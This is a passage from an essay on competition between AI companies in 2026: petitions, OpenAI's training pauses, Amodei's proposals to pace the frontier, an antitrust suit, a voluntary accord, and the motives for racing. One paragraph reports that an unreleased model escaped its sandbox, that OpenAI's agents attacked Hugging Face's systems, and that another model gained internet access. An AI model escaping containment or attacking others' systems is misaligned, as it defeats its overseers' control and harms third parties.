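The signers did not promise to slow down, so signing did not set their companies back. But the petition could provide some of the assurance that Plous's superpowers lacked. A researcher at OpenAI could now see that hundreds of people at Anthropic shared her worries, and people at Anthropic could see the same about OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the remaining problem as one of acting alone, because each company thought it would lose too much by slowing down first.

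OpenAI did slow down briefly. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the pause, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules.

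That pause lasted two weeks. A second began on 20 September, after another research model gained limited access to the internet. It covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. During this pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies be required to document their safety measures before continuing this kind of training. The pause ended on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the controls under which training had resumed, including a ban on live internet access.

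These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, but not that it would make a large sacrifice for other people's safety. Models that break out and attack other companies expose OpenAI to lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers, so a company that cared only about its own profits might also have paused. The pauses were also too short to show much about whether rivals would exploit a longer one.

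### Rivals call for a slower pace

On 12 September, between the two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that went further than the petition. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety research needed time to keep up, and he proposed three steps.

The first was to let independent evaluators work inside each company, with employee-level access. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third was to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably within a day or so. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too.

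Evaluators are useful mainly because they let rivals and governments check whether a company is keeping its promises, much as the seismometers in Kazakhstan did. They do not slow a company down much by themselves. Amodei called their use the key to verifying any agreement on pace.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thought the companies saw their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. His description is closer to an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma no assurance about its rival would persuade a company to slow down.

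The companies may still prefer to exploit each other's restraint, whatever they say. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. Altman said OpenAI would delay its offering because of safety concerns, and the delay could be expensive. The trustee objection applies to all these executives, since much of the money they would give up belongs to shareholders. But they are also responsible for risks to billions of people who have no shares or vote in the companies.

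### A lawsuit and a voluntary accord

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the chief executives' public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

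Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver to start work on safety. Meanwhile, lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws were urging the companies to agree among themselves on a slower pace, which is close to what the plaintiffs said was illegal.

The suit raises a difficulty with treating cooperation as the moral choice. Companies that agree to keep prices high are also cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense. Askell and colleagues pointed out that competition is good for the public in a price war but can be bad for it when companies compete by neglecting safety. A slower pace might reduce the risk of a disaster but also delay better products for customers. To decide whether it is right, we have to count the effects on people outside the companies.

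On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), from the Indian news site Webindia123, called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

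A moral obligation to keep a promise could influence people who already want to keep it. It would do little to restrain a company that behaves like Hume's knave, or to reassure a company that suspects its rival of doing so. The audits may therefore be the most useful part of the accord, provided someone outside the company can see the results.

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators and had taken further voluntary steps. He also proposed a law that would require testing and evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pace the most advanced development. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By early December, several companies had made voluntary safety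 commitments and their leaders had called for a common pace, but the companies were still racing.

### Moral reasons to race

Askell and colleagues usually treated companies as if they cared only about profit. They considered this a worst case, because they expected other motives to favour caution and "rarely push against it". The record of arms races and AI races suggests they were too optimistic.

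Prestige is one such motive. In 1946, after the American secretary of state had talked down to him, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain needed its own atomic bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". Scientists and engineers can also want to be first for its own sake. A researcher who would gladly accept a lower salary may find it much harder to let a rival make the discovery she has worked towards for ten years.

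A sense of national duty can have a similar effect. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. People who do this work may believe they are protecting their country and feel guilty at the thought of leaving it undefended.

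Compassion can also be a reason to hurry. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay means more people suffer or die from diseases that AI could have cured. He still supports a slower pace because he thinks a year or two of extra safety research could prevent much greater harm.

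The belief that one's own side would be the safer winner may be the most powerful of these motives, because it turns concern for everyone's safety into a reason to race. In the earlier example, the careful company was right to stay in the race if its 5% risk and its rivals' 15% were accurate and its presence did not hurry them. But if three companies each believe that their own risk is 5% and the others' is 15%, all three will race with a clear conscience, although at most one of them can be right about all three figures. This is an easy mistake to make honestly, because each company knows its own good intentions better than its rivals'.

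People can keep working on a weapon after their original reason for building it is gone. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, some in the hope of ending the war with Japan and others to see whether the bomb would work.

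Counting moral satisfaction can therefore favour either restraint or racing, depending on whether people would feel guilty about creating a danger or about letting someone worse win. Two leaders with equally strong consciences could make opposite choices because they disagree about who is more careful or how fast a rival is moving.

### What public statements can tell us

We cannot tell which of these motives moves a particular leader from their public statements. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he spoke of future generations. In private, according to his speechwriter William Safire, he said that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Both reasons may have been sincere, but from the speech alone we might give conscience too much credit.

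Observers disagree about Amodei in the same way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that make it harder to overtake. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics see such warnings as a business strategy, and Quartz read an essay Amodei published in January partly as an attempt to position his company. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, thinks instead that Amodei feels a genuine duty to describe the dangers he sees.

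He could have said this out of conscience or for commercial advantage. Suppose we think the two motives are equally likely in a chief executive. If 90% of those moved by conscience would call for a slower pace, and so would 80% of those moved by commercial advantage, hearing the call should raise our estimate that the motive is conscience from 50% to only about 53%. The call is stronger evidence of conscience if it comes from a company that is behind, since a slower pace would make it harder to catch up. For this reason, Altman's support for a slowdown may be stronger evidence than Amodei's, though OpenAI had just had serious accidents and needed to reassure the public.

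The petition avoids part of this problem, because 267 of its first 1,134 signers withheld their names on the day it appeared and so could not have been trying to impress the public. But their anonymity also protected them from any loss, and many may have owned shares in the companies they hoped to slow down together.

Giving up money is usually better evidence of conscience. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a short-term loss, but says that it doesn't always, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions. Even a real sacrifice can be an investment. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. If the practices attract enough talented people, the company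 may eventually earn back what it spent on them, and even a company with no conscience would have reason to adopt them.
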